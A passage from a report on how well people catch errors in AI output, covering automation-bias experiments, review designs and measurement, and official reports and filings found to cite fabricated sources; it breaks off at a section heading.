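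*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because descriptions of such details rarely appear online and the model they used nearly always got them wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, which is sometimes the right response.

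In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could ask the AI declined 6%. The researchers then repeated the experiment with wrong answers prepared in advance, and the figures were 44% and 3%. People with access to the AI answered more questions and got fewer right. In this second experiment, 28% of answers were correct without AI and 10% with it, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

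Financial incentives didn't remove the effect. Some participants in that study gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, so answering made sense only if they were more than 50% sure. With the AI available, they declined 2% of the questions and got 17% right, losing about 6 cents a question, when they could have lost nothing by declining every question.

In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as summaries do in many search engines. Without money at stake, people who saw it declined to answer 1% of the questions, compared with 35% among people who saw no AI answer. The effect therefore doesn't depend on people choosing to ask the AI.

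These experiments show that a ready answer changes people's judgement of whether they know enough to answer. That matters to an organisation whose staff should sometimes write "we could not confirm this" or leave a line blank, as the police officer looking for the club's last match in Britain needed to be able to do. The experiments don't measure whether AI makes people less accurate in ordinary use, because the advice was almost always wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues chose an older, weaker model to get wrong answers, and newer models often answered the same questions correctly.

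### Confident wording and explanations

The usual explanation for results like these is that the model's wording is fluent and confident. People who are unsure tend to hesitate, which gives listeners a reason to check what they say, but a model's flat statement gives no such cue. However, neither Shaw and Nave nor Marcoccia and colleagues compared confident answers with hesitant ones, so their experiments don't isolate the effect of the wording.

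The evidence on explanations is more direct, because some of the experiments Blanchard and colleagues review compared answers with and without them. Simply adding an explanation can make people rely more on an answer, whether it is right or wrong. In one experiment, people who received explanations rated the answers more highly, asked fewer follow-up questions and relied more on incorrect answers. This supports NIST's warning about confabulated reasoning, though it doesn't show that a long explanation is worse than a short one.

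By contrast, people relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources or contained noticeable inconsistencies. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. The benefit of citing a source presumably depends on someone opening it.

### Effort and time

Objecting to an AI's output usually takes more work than accepting it. To test whether this matters, Beck and colleagues required half of their workers to type in the right figure whenever they marked one incorrect, while the other half only had to click. The typing group corrected fewer figures and missed more errors.

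This result is prominent in the study's abstract, but the same workers also flagged fewer correct figures as wrong. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors. The extra effort seems to have made people more willing to accept figures in general, but no worse at telling right ones from wrong ones.

More than half of the scored figures in the experiment were wrong. Errors will be much rarer in most offices, so if reviewers there became more willing to accept output, their overall accuracy would improve because they would raise fewer false alarms, even though they would miss more of the real errors. A manager tracking overall accuracy would conclude that the new correction form was working well.

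Clinicians' edits to AI-drafted notes fit the same explanation. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* is a pilot study of software that listens to a consultation and drafts the record. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 15% of the notes unedited. These figures cover the 960 of 7,545 notes for which the vendor reported edits. The researchers didn't count errors in the unedited notes, some of which may have needed no change. But individual physicians' averages ranged from 2% to 69% of words changed, which is hard to explain by differences in the drafts alone.

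In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, time pressure made people less accurate but no more likely to follow wrong AI advice. Half of the 485 participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle, and half had no limit. Those with the time limit followed wrong advice 72% of the time, compared with 75% for those without one. Among people who used the AI often, the share of right answers on puzzles with wrong advice was 12% with the limit and 20% without it, though this counts running out of time as a wrong answer.

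The puzzles also differ from the benefits officer's rushed approvals because someone solving a puzzle has all the information needed and lacks only time to think. An officer who hasn't opened the file can't learn what it contains by being more sceptical.

More time doesn't guarantee better checking. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the time workers spent had almost no direct correlation with their accuracy. After the researchers adjusted for workers' age, attitudes and other characteristics, slower workers caught more errors and were more accurate, but also raised more false alarms.

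### Omissions and rare errors

Everything the emissions workers needed to judge was on the screen, but a summary doesn't show what it leaves out. If an AI-drafted discharge letter gives the wrong dose of a drug, a doctor may notice that the number looks high. But if it omits the patient's penicillin allergy, every sentence may be true, with nothing to alert the doctor to the omission.

*For the record*, a review of AI tools that draft clinical notes from speech, reports that omissions may be particularly hard to identify. To find them, a clinician has to work out from memory or the original record what the note should contain, which is close to doing the work again. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, a clinician who sees 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing.

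Another difficulty is that when errors are rare, most flags are false. If 2% of items are wrong and a reviewer catches 80% of errors but wrongly flags 10% of sound items, only 14% of the flags will be correct. Colleagues will soon complain, which gives the reviewer a good reason to flag less. The reviewer will then raise fewer false alarms but miss more errors. Attention may also drift when page after page turns out to be fine.

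These experiments are weak evidence of how strong this effect is, because errors were frequent in all of them. Four of the seven scored figures were wrong in the emissions task, as were about half of the answers in the puzzles and nearly all of those in the film questions. Beck and colleagues did test whether a good start makes people less vigilant. The first three figures were all right for half of the workers and all wrong for the others, but this made no meaningful difference to how well they judged the next seven. However, three figures are far too few to reproduce the effect of reading 300 sound summaries in a row.

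Errors can be much rarer at work than in these experiments. Someone checking answers like GPT-5's on EU data protection law would read dozens of sound claims for each bad one.

### Whether expertise protects

Professionals might be expected to catch more errors than online workers because they know more about their subject and have more to lose from a mistake. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a relevant randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically.

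In a mid-2025 study, physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Other physicians, who didn't know which group was which, marked the reasoning. The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment.

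The physicians who received error-free advice gave the right leading diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those whose advice contained errors in half of the cases. If the second group did as well as the first on the unaltered cases, they were right on about 62% of the altered ones. So the errors misled them often, but in well under half of the altered cases.

The trial's results depend partly on how many physicians used the AI, as well as on how well they caught its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* notes that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, and the others couldn't be misled by advice they never read. The trial also had no group of untrained physicians, so it can't show whether the 20 hours of training helped, only that training and a medical degree together weren't enough to keep physicians from being misled.

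Research on earlier systems is more encouraging about experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed experiments with AI that explains its recommendations. Nine showed evidence of automation bias and four did not. The four that did not all gave experts tasks that fitted their work, and the bias was much weaker in the similarly designed studies that did find it. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, who had no stake in the task and little knowledge of it.

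The survey suggests that much of the automation bias in the literature may come from participants who had no reason to review carefully. That is plausible, but the studies also differed in their tasks. Most studies that found the bias asked participants for predictions, which are harder to judge than facts about the present. The physicians in Pakistan were experts doing a realistic task, though with fictional patients, and they still did markedly worse when given flawed advice.

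Expert knowledge probably helps most with the errors the online workers were worst at catching, those that look right unless the reader knows the rule. It helps less with facts an expert has no reason to know. A barrister may recognise at once that an argument misstates the law, but won't remember the page number of every case. Liu and colleagues found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number was growing each year. Some of these filings came from people without a lawyer, and the count doesn't show how many false citations lawyers caught before filing.

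Stories of programmers catching errors have the opposite bias. The Softjourn engineer who stopped at a suspicious package and the curl maintainers who rejected a backwards fix are on record because they noticed the problem. None of the experiments described here tested programmers or security analysts. Programmers can run the code, and analysts may have hundreds of alerts to get through in a shift, so either group might catch errors at a different rate from the people tested.

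Attitudes to AI also affect how well people catch its errors. In the emissions task, workers with less favourable views of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, though they raised more false alarms. Beck and colleagues had measured these views a week earlier, in a survey that fewer than half of the workers took. Shaw and Nave likewise found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) warns employers that the people keenest to use AI may be the least likely to question it. These people are also the most likely to volunteer to review a company's AI output.

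### Reviewers who reject or rewrite

People don't always accept AI output. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of AI that drafts replies to patients' messages. In three studies of everyday use, clinicians used only 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafts. The 17.5% figure rose to 35.8% in a follow-up that added nurses, but clinicians in that study used 2.6% of the drafts with few or no edits.

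Low use of the drafts doesn't show that clinicians were good at detecting errors. Clinicians in one of the studies complained about the drafts' tone and relevance as well as their accuracy, and none of the usage figures shows how many rejected drafts were sound or how many accepted ones were wrong. But the figures do show that professionals don't approve everything a machine drafts. Effort may again explain the contrast with clinic notes, which physicians mostly left alone. A clinician can write a three-sentence reply from scratch in a minute, but a full record of a consultation takes much longer.

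Review has also worked well in some settings. *For the record* cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition mistakes often produce a word that makes no sense in the sentence, and a clinician who was in the room knows what the note should contain, but few readers of an AI-written report have either advantage.

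When people see an AI fail, they rely on it less. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five had failed. Participants could then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The bids measured participants' willingness to rely on the tool, not their ability to find errors, because the researchers told them which attempts had failed.

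Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Someone who multiplied the reward by the success rate they had seen would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. So people who saw the best version of the tool seem to have undervalued it. The comparison is rough because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their ability to do so.

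Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones. The difference, 23 cents against 25, wasn't statistically significant, so managers can't rely on one absurd mistake to make staff careful.

In the first study of the puzzle experiment, by contrast, nobody told participants which answers were wrong, and their confidence didn't fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose. People seem to trust an AI slightly less when they know about its errors. If staff miss most of those errors, their organisation can therefore expect them to keep trusting the AI.

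### How far these results carry

The experiments measured different things, so there is no sensible average.

| People and task | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers checking emissions figures | Errors flagged, depending on the kind of error | 31% to 82% |
| People solving puzzles | Wrong AI answers rejected by those who consulted it, without pay or feedback | 20% to 28% |
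| People answering film questions | Right answers when the available AI advice was wrong | 7% to 17% |
| Physicians diagnosing written cases | Right leading diagnosis when the advice contained an error | About 62%, inferred from the group averages |

Only the first row is strictly a detection rate. The film figures look worst partly because the questions were hard. People without AI got only about 30% right, so a participant could distrust the AI completely and still not know the answer.

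Researchers plant errors to measure how many people catch, because with naturally occurring errors nobody knows how many the reviewers and the researchers both missed. But the result depends largely on which errors they plant. In the study by Beck and colleagues, people caught four in five confused digits but fewer than one in three breaches of the definitions.

The artificial setting could have raised or lowered the rates. Online workers earn little from being careful and face no consequences if they miss a false figure, so they may do worse than employees. But they may also do better, because they have one task, no interruptions and are explicitly asked whether the figure is correct, while most people who read an AI-drafted report at work are trying to get something else done. The sessions were also short, at ten tables or six cases, so they do not show the effects of boredom after many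 documents or of any skill reviewers gain with practice.

Several of the models are out of date, including GPT-4o, which was used in the puzzles and the physicians' trial. Their age matters less than it would in a test of the models, because the researchers controlled the errors. A newer trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, planted errors in ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations in the same way to test a remedy.

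Newer models change the mix of errors that reviewers see. If future models make fewer of the slips that people catch best, a larger share of the remaining errors will be misapplied rules, missing exceptions and sources that don't quite support the claim. Reviewers could then catch a smaller share of errors than they do now, even if they are just as careful.

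## What improves human checking, and how much still gets through

Researchers have tried to raise detection rates by changing what reviewers see and when they see it. Many of these changes lead people to accept fewer wrong answers, but some also lead them to reject more right ones or take longer.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing means designing a tool so that people have to think before they can accept its answer. For example, the tool may hide its suggestion until they have recorded their own decision, or make them wait to see it.

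In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an early test of this idea, 199 online workers looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. On the questions where the AI was wrong, people picked the right ingredient 8% of the time when they saw the suggestion with a simple explanation, 27% with a forcing step, and 49% without AI. The forcing step therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

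Across all the questions, people in the forcing groups were right 57% of the time, about the same as the 56% for those who saw simple explanations. Working back from these averages suggests that when the AI was right, people in the forcing groups were right about 67% of the time, against 72% for those who saw simple explanations. The forcing groups also rated the system as more complex.

Later results conflict. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI advice on whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Committing to an answer first also gives only limited protection. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered reasoning questions from a law school entrance test before seeing advice from GPT-4o. When plain advice was wrong and differed from their own answer, they switched to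 it 56% of the time.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared forcing methods for AI-assisted writing. They gave 214 people five tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft, and planted errors in three of them. One group had to identify the assumptions behind steps in the plan, another had to consider what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

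The assumptions group accepted faulty drafts least often and the what-if group most often. Only the difference between those two groups was statistically significant, so this comparison doesn't show that either exercise is better than none. Overall workload ratings didn't differ significantly between the groups.

A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, contradicts the raw averages in two ways. It gives the assumptions group less than half the control group's odds of judging a draft correctly, and it reports that people did better on the faulty drafts, when the raw averages show they did worse. These reversals suggest that the analysis may have counted wrong judgements as right ones. The assumptions exercise helped if the analysis made this mistake, but otherwise it did harm. This evidence isn't enough for an organisation to adopt the method without running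 its own trial.

Forcing reviewers to decide before they see the AI's output has a more basic problem when documents are long. A benefits officer would have to read the file to decide a claim before seeing the AI's recommendation, and the AI was supposed to save that work. A less demanding version is to have reviewers write down one or two things they expect the draft to contain, such as the main figure, before they open it.

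### Warnings and signs of uncertainty

General warnings are easy to add, but Blanchard and colleagues conclude that they have the weakest and most mixed effects of the methods reviewed. In one experiment, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how far they followed its diagnostic advice.

Bo and colleagues had more success with a one-sentence reminder to verify the advice and adapt it to the problem. They also tested highlighting words where the model's uncertainty was high, and giving advice that implied an answer without stating it. The table shows their results for the reasoning questions, counting only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

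| Form of advice | Wrong advice resisted | Right advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 44% | 66% |
| With a disclaimer | 56% | 71% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 62% | 52% |
| With the answer only implied | 63% | 58% |

The disclaimer was the only change that significantly improved the balance between resisting wrong advice and following right advice, and it added little time. It did not significantly improve that balance when the same people estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. The whole session typically took under ten minutes, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message they see every day.

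The right-hand column matters because, where errors are rare, rejecting even slightly more good output can outweigh the errors caught. Suppose the AI is right in 96 of every 100 disagreements with staff. At the rates in the table, staff would make the right choice in about 65 of the 100 with plain advice but only 52 with highlighting. The fall in that column from 66% to 52% wasn't statistically significant, so the true effect may be smaller. In the jar task, people also spent nearly twice as long on the implied answer as on plain advice, relative to their first attempt.

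*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes an experiment that gave 192 people difficult medical questions with AI answers, half of them wrong. Highlighting uncertain words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. When people were instead shown the model's uncertainty about each step of its reasoning, they checked less, opening a link on 32% of questions, down from 56%, and searching the web less. No version of the uncertainty display significantly changed accuracy or the time people took.

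The two experiments differed in several ways that might explain their conflicting results. Bo and colleagues' participants had already worked out an answer and weren't supposed to look anything up, while Villavicencio and colleagues provided links and a search tool. Some people may have relied on the uncertainty display instead of using the links or search tool. The highlights also mark improbable words rather than false claims, so they can miss false claims made up of probable words and flag unusual words that are correct.

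Wording may work better than colour. Villavicencio and colleagues cite earlier research in which answers beginning "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than impersonal statements of uncertainty did. Such wording can help only if the model tends to express doubt when it is wrong.

Descriptions of where an AI tends to fail look more promising than general warnings. Blanchard and colleagues report that such descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the AI appropriately in three kinds of task, though they consider the evidence limited. For instance, a company might tell its reviewers that a tool often takes figures from the wrong year. It would have to record the errors it finds and update the description when the supplier changes the model. Reviewers might pay less attention to errors the description leaves out.

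### Making checking easier than doing the task

Explanations can make people trust wrong answers more. In five experiments with 731 people, which *AI Watchdog* also describes, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A route drawn through a maze meets this condition because following a line is easier than finding the way out. But checking a paragraph that explains why a supplier is reliable may mean investigating the supplier from the beginning.

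*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to check. This suggests that reviewers need evidence they can use quickly, such as a link to the exact page and a quotation from it.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested which parts of an AI fact-checker's output help people judge whether sentences written by Gemini are accurate. The fact-checker had searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. Some people saw only the search results and quotations, while others also saw the reasoning, the verdict or the fact-checker's confidence.

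The main comparison used 280 sentences for which the fact-checker's verdict was uncertain. Seeing only the evidence raised people's accuracy from 71% to 79% when the verdict was right and made no significant difference when it was wrong. People who also saw the reasoning and verdict reached 84% to 86% when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. Showing the evidence but not the verdict was the only version that helped when the verdict was right and did no significant harm when it was wrong.

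The benefit faded with practice. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of people, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75% to 83%. On the difficult sentences, the evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing people the full output, including the verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than they were unaided. An organisation that adopts such a tool therefore needs to retest it once its reviewers have gained experience.

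Jain and colleagues also divided the work. Of 1,918 sentences, the AI judged those it was confident about, and people were sent the other 280. The AI alone was right on 87.7% of sentences. Adding people's judgements raised this to 89.3%, or 91.3% when people had the evidence. Those gains required several people to vote on each difficult sentence, and an AI whose confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy. People would not have seen any errors the AI made confidently.

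Preventing overreliance doesn't by itself improve accuracy. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people an AI's two best answers helped only on questions the AI had got right. Giving people smaller parts of the problem, without the AI's answers, had an effect that didn't depend on whether the AI had been right, but it left them only about as accurate as people without help.

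Some AI help is worth having even if people occasionally accept its mistakes. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for reviewing court rulings against people who hadn't responded to a claim. Unaided reviewers did worse than the tool on every legal requirement. Reviewers who used it caught most of its mistakes, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost by following its incorrect advice.

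### Training, experience and accountability

Training people to use an AI may not teach them to check it. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which researchers knowingly gave management consultants a task that GPT-4 handled badly.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes |
| GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes |

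The consultants who received the overview were the fastest and the most often wrong. The results don't show why, but the overview may have increased their confidence in the tool. They saved 11.5 minutes each but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per 100 than consultants without AI. Lijo divides 11.5 by 0.245 to get 47 minutes, so using the AI saved time overall only if someone could find and undo a wrong answer in less time than that.

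Experience helps, but relying on it requires senior staff. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

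None of these experiments tested whether reviewers catch more errors when they are personally accountable for the errors they miss. The closest evidence is about money and is mixed. Bo and colleagues paid a bonus for correct answers, yet many people still followed wrong advice, as they did in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments. But Lijo cites research showing that people weigh the effort of checking against what is at stake, so accountability may help where checking is practical. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends leaving the verdict with a named person, but warns that this person may see too little, arrive too late or lack the authority to stop the work.

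### How many errors get through

Even with these improvements, reviewers will miss some errors, and an organisation can estimate how many. If N is the number of drafts, q the share with a material error, a the share of those errors that an automated check removes, and d the reviewers' detection rate for the rest, then

errors that get through = N × q × (1 − a) × (1 − d)

The figures below are illustrative, and each faulty draft contains one error.

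| Situation, for 1,000 drafts a month | Errors at the start | Left after the tool | Reviewers' detection rate | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers only | 40 | 40 | 60% | 16 |
| Tool first, with independent failures | 40 | 20 | 60% | 8 |
| Tool first, with harder errors left | 40 | 20 | 40% | 12 |
| Better model, with reviewers only | 10 | 10 | 40% | 6 |

Whether 8 or 12 errors get through depends on which errors the tool removes. Suppose 20 of the 40 errors are easy to spot, such as a wrong total, and reviewers catch 80% of them. The other 20 are misapplied rules, and reviewers catch 40% of those, so they catch 60% overall. If the tool removes half of each kind, reviewers still catch 60% of the remaining 20 and miss 8. If it removes all the easy errors and none of the others, reviewers catch 40% of the remaining 20 and miss 12.

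At worst, the tool removes only errors that reviewers would have caught anyway, and the same 16 still get through. At best, it removes all 16 that reviewers would have missed, and none get through. The organisation therefore can't predict the result just from knowing that the tool catches half of all errors and reviewers catch 60%. It also needs the reviewers' detection rate for errors the tool has missed.

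Adding more AI checkers raises the same problem because AI judges share training data and belong to related model families (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 2026).

In the last row of the table, a better model cuts the error rate from 4% to 1%. If reviewers still caught 60% of errors, 4 would get through. But people searching for something tend to miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. If detection falls to 40%, 6 get through. That is still far fewer than the 16 that get through at the 4% error rate, but a forecast of 4 would be too optimistic.

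Believing that a model is reliable can also reduce checking, whether or not the belief is true. Lijo had an AI reviewer check the figures in draft financial briefs against company filings, and 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer's instructions gave the true error rate, no errors got through. When the instructions gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer looked up no figures in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. The reviewer was an AI, and its instructions also stated what checks and errors cost, so this isn't direct evidence about people. But it is a reason to be careful about telling reviewers that a new model rarely makes mistakes.

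### Planting errors to measure reviewers

To use the formula, an organisation needs to know its own reviewers' detection rate. To measure it, someone who isn't reviewing inserts known errors into drafts that experts have already checked, then mixes those drafts into the normal queue. Reviewers should know that the organisation does this, but not which drafts contain the errors. The person running the test counts how many planted errors the reviewers find and how many correct drafts they reject, and makes sure that no planted error remains in anything the organisation releases.

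Planting only a few errors gives a very imprecise estimate of reviewers' detection rate. If reviewers catch 6 of 10, the true rate could plausibly be from about 26% to 88%. If they catch 30 of 50, the range narrows to about 45% to 74%. But adding 50 faulty drafts to a queue of 1,000 with 10 natural errors makes errors about six times as common, so reviewers may become more alert than usual. Spreading the test over several months reduces this distortion.

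The planted errors should resemble those the AI makes, and organisations should break down the results by kind of error. Lijo's AI reviewer caught 89% of figures taken from the wrong company but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds, such as figures from the wrong period. An organisation that planted mainly the first kind would overestimate its protection. Lijo also cites research showing that planted errors can overstate detection in general. An expert can provide a second estimate, based on natural errors, by rechecking a random sample of accepted drafts.

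Planted errors can also test whether a change to the review process works. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) used 145 of them to test two AI models that reviewed research papers. The models found only a small fraction, but a one-sentence instruction to verify the content roughly doubled their detection rate. An organisation could also use planted errors to test a new checklist for its human reviewers, comparing detection rates, false alarms and review time with and without it.

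### Matching review to consequences

Reviewing every draft equally spends too much time on trivial ones and too little on those that could do serious harm. Lijo adapts a model from search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden objects, to estimate how long a check should last. It assumes that a reviewer who checks for V minutes finds an error, if there is one, with probability

1 − e^(−V/κ)

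Here κ is the average time needed to find an error that is present. A found error takes R minutes to repair, and a missed one costs c minutes later, so finding it saves c − R. Another minute of checking finds an error with probability of about (q/κ) × e^(−V/κ). The reviewer should stop when the expected saving from one more minute falls to one minute, which happens at

V = κ × ln(q × (c − R)/κ)

If the expression inside the logarithm is below 1, checking isn't worth the time. The table applies the formula to an error rate of 4%, with an average of 5 minutes to find an error and 10 to repair it. These figures are illustrative too.

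| Cost of a missed error | Checking time per draft | Errors that get through per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | None | 40 |
| 10 hours | 8 minutes | 8 or 9 |
| 100 hours | 19 minutes | About 1 |

Suppose that of 1,000 drafts, 700 belong in the first row, 250 in the second and 50 in the third. Checking them according to the table takes about 49 hours, while giving every draft 8 minutes takes about 130. More errors get through, about 30 instead of 8 or 9, but nearly all of them are easy to fix, and the 50 most important drafts get more than twice as much attention. Someone still has to recheck a sample of the unreviewed drafts to detect any rise in their error rate.

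The model probably overstates the benefit of extra time because it assumes that a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find any error. The emissions workers in Beck and colleagues' study gained little from spending longer, and rereading a draft can't reveal facts that are missing from it. For the drafts that matter most, a deeper review should therefore include opening the sources or bringing in a specialist, as well as more time.

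The time for all this belongs in the business case for using AI. Lijo cites figures from GDPval, an OpenAI test based on professional tasks, in which experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a finished one. Even if the AI produced a perfect draft instantly, an expert who reviewed every draft could work only 3.7 times as fast. A manager who expects staff to work ten times as fast is allowing 40 minutes per task, less than half the time the review alone requires.

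## Fabricated sources in official reports and court filings

Planted errors can test individual reviewers, but some of the best evidence about whole organisations comes from published documents that cited nonexistent sources. Several of these documents had passed formal review, and one had cabinet approval, before anyone outside looked up the references.

### Reviewers who didn't open the links

In October and November 2025, ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, published two reports containing false sources. In one of them, 26 of the 492 footnotes were wrong, according to heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*. Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German university, grew suspicious because some passages seemed inconclusive and many links didn't work. A dead link alone is weak evidence of fabrication because websites often move their pages, but the address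 of one supposed Microsoft page about a Russian hacking group contained the name APT29, and Microsoft calls that group Midnight Blizzard.

ENISA's October report, *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025), thanks two European networks and a partnership programme for "feedback and validation", and four other bodies for comments. These reviewers may well have concentrated on whether the report described the threats correctly and assumed that ENISA had checked the footnotes.

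Christian Dietrich, one of the German researchers, said a single click would have been enough, though it would have had to be on one of the faulty footnotes. If opening the links would have exposed all 26 errors, a reviewer who checked 10 footnotes at random would have had a 42% chance of finding at least one. Checking 50 would have raised that chance to 94% and taken perhaps an hour.

ENISA took responsibility and blamed human error. The log in the corrected October report has two entries, for December 2025 and January 2026, each described only as "References edited". Someone who had relied on the first edition couldn't tell from the log which sources were false.

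South Africa's draft national AI policy went through a more senior review. The Cabinet approved it on 25 March and 1 April 2026, and the government published it on 10 April for two months of public comment, according to African News Agency's *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fictitious sources* (2026). News24 then reported that several of the academic journals cited in the policy were "completely fictitious". ITWeb reports that this prompted the communications department to check, and the department confirmed the problem. Article One, a civil rights group, counted at least six invented sources among the 67 in the bibliography, according to iAfrica.

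The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft in late April. He promised consequences for "those responsible for drafting and quality assurance" in a statement reproduced in *The hallucinatory irony of it all* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Fasken. So the department had people responsible for quality, and they either skipped the bibliography or missed the errors. Cabinet approval would not have caught the errors if ministers took the references on trust, as they normally would. Fasken expected the policy's general direction to survive because the draft was based on a 2024 framework that was still in place.

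### Readers who knew the subject

The consulting firm Deloitte wrote a 234-page report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations about a computer system used to police welfare payments. According to *Law Lecturer Criticizes Deloitte’s AI-Written Government Report*, it contained ten references to a book that doesn't exist and an invented quotation from a federal judge, whose name it misspelt. Dr Rudge, the lecturer, became suspicious because the report cited his colleagues' books in support of conclusions that didn't fit their work, which a civil servant who hadn't read those books would not have noticed.

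Rudge contacted the *Australian Financial Review*, which published the story in August 2025. Deloitte issued a corrected report in September and later refunded part of its A$440,000 fee, although published accounts give different amounts for the refund.

A US lawsuit gives a much fuller account of how someone checked an official document. In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced new conditions for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. Programmes would have to teach "body literacy", which HHS defined as understanding how a healthy body functions. Its two funding notices cited seven works between them. Hennepin County in Minnesota and three other plaintiffs sued, and a legal assistant working for their lawyers tried to find all seven. Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs' Motion for Stay* (2026) includes a sworn declaration describing the search.

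A web search found exact matches for only two of the seven citations. For the other five, the assistant looked for the cited journal issue or publisher, then checked the authors' publication lists. One article was cited as pages 1 to 8 of the March 2012 issue of the *American Journal of Public Health*, but the print articles in that issue start at page 388. Another was cited as a study of adolescents with overlapping sexual relationships. One of the named authors had published a study with almost the same title, but in a different journal and about people aged 18 to 39. Software that accepts near matches might have passed this citation, even though replacing adults with adolescents made an irrelevant study look relevant.

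Two of the seven works appeared to be invented, and three others weren't in the journals HHS credited, according to HealthDay's *Community health grants spared for now* (2026). On 19 August, the judge in the case, Cooper, temporarily barred HHS from carrying out the new policy (*Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). K-12 Dive reports that he didn't order HHS to restore the grants it had already ended, because he doubted his court had the power to.

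Cooper found HHS's policy "likely arbitrary and capricious" and the evidence for it inadequate, so the false citations were not the only reason HHS lost this round. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), which quotes his opinion at length, points out that the law reserves three-quarters of the programme's money for approaches that rigorous evaluation has proved effective. Yet HHS acknowledged in its own notice a "near absence" of national standards for teaching body literacy. The false citations therefore appeared where HHS most needed evidence and had little. If someone asked a chatbot for studies showing that body literacy works, they asked the kind of leading question the NCSC warns about.

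A year earlier, in May 2025, the White House published a report on children's health led by the HHS secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. *The Washington Post* found that at least 21 of its 522 footnotes led to dead pages and that several of the studies it cited didn't exist, according to HealthDay. The White House press secretary called the errors "formatting issues", and a revised version appeared within hours, iAfrica reports. That left little time to reconsider every claim that had depended on a faulty reference.

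### False references in evidence to parliament

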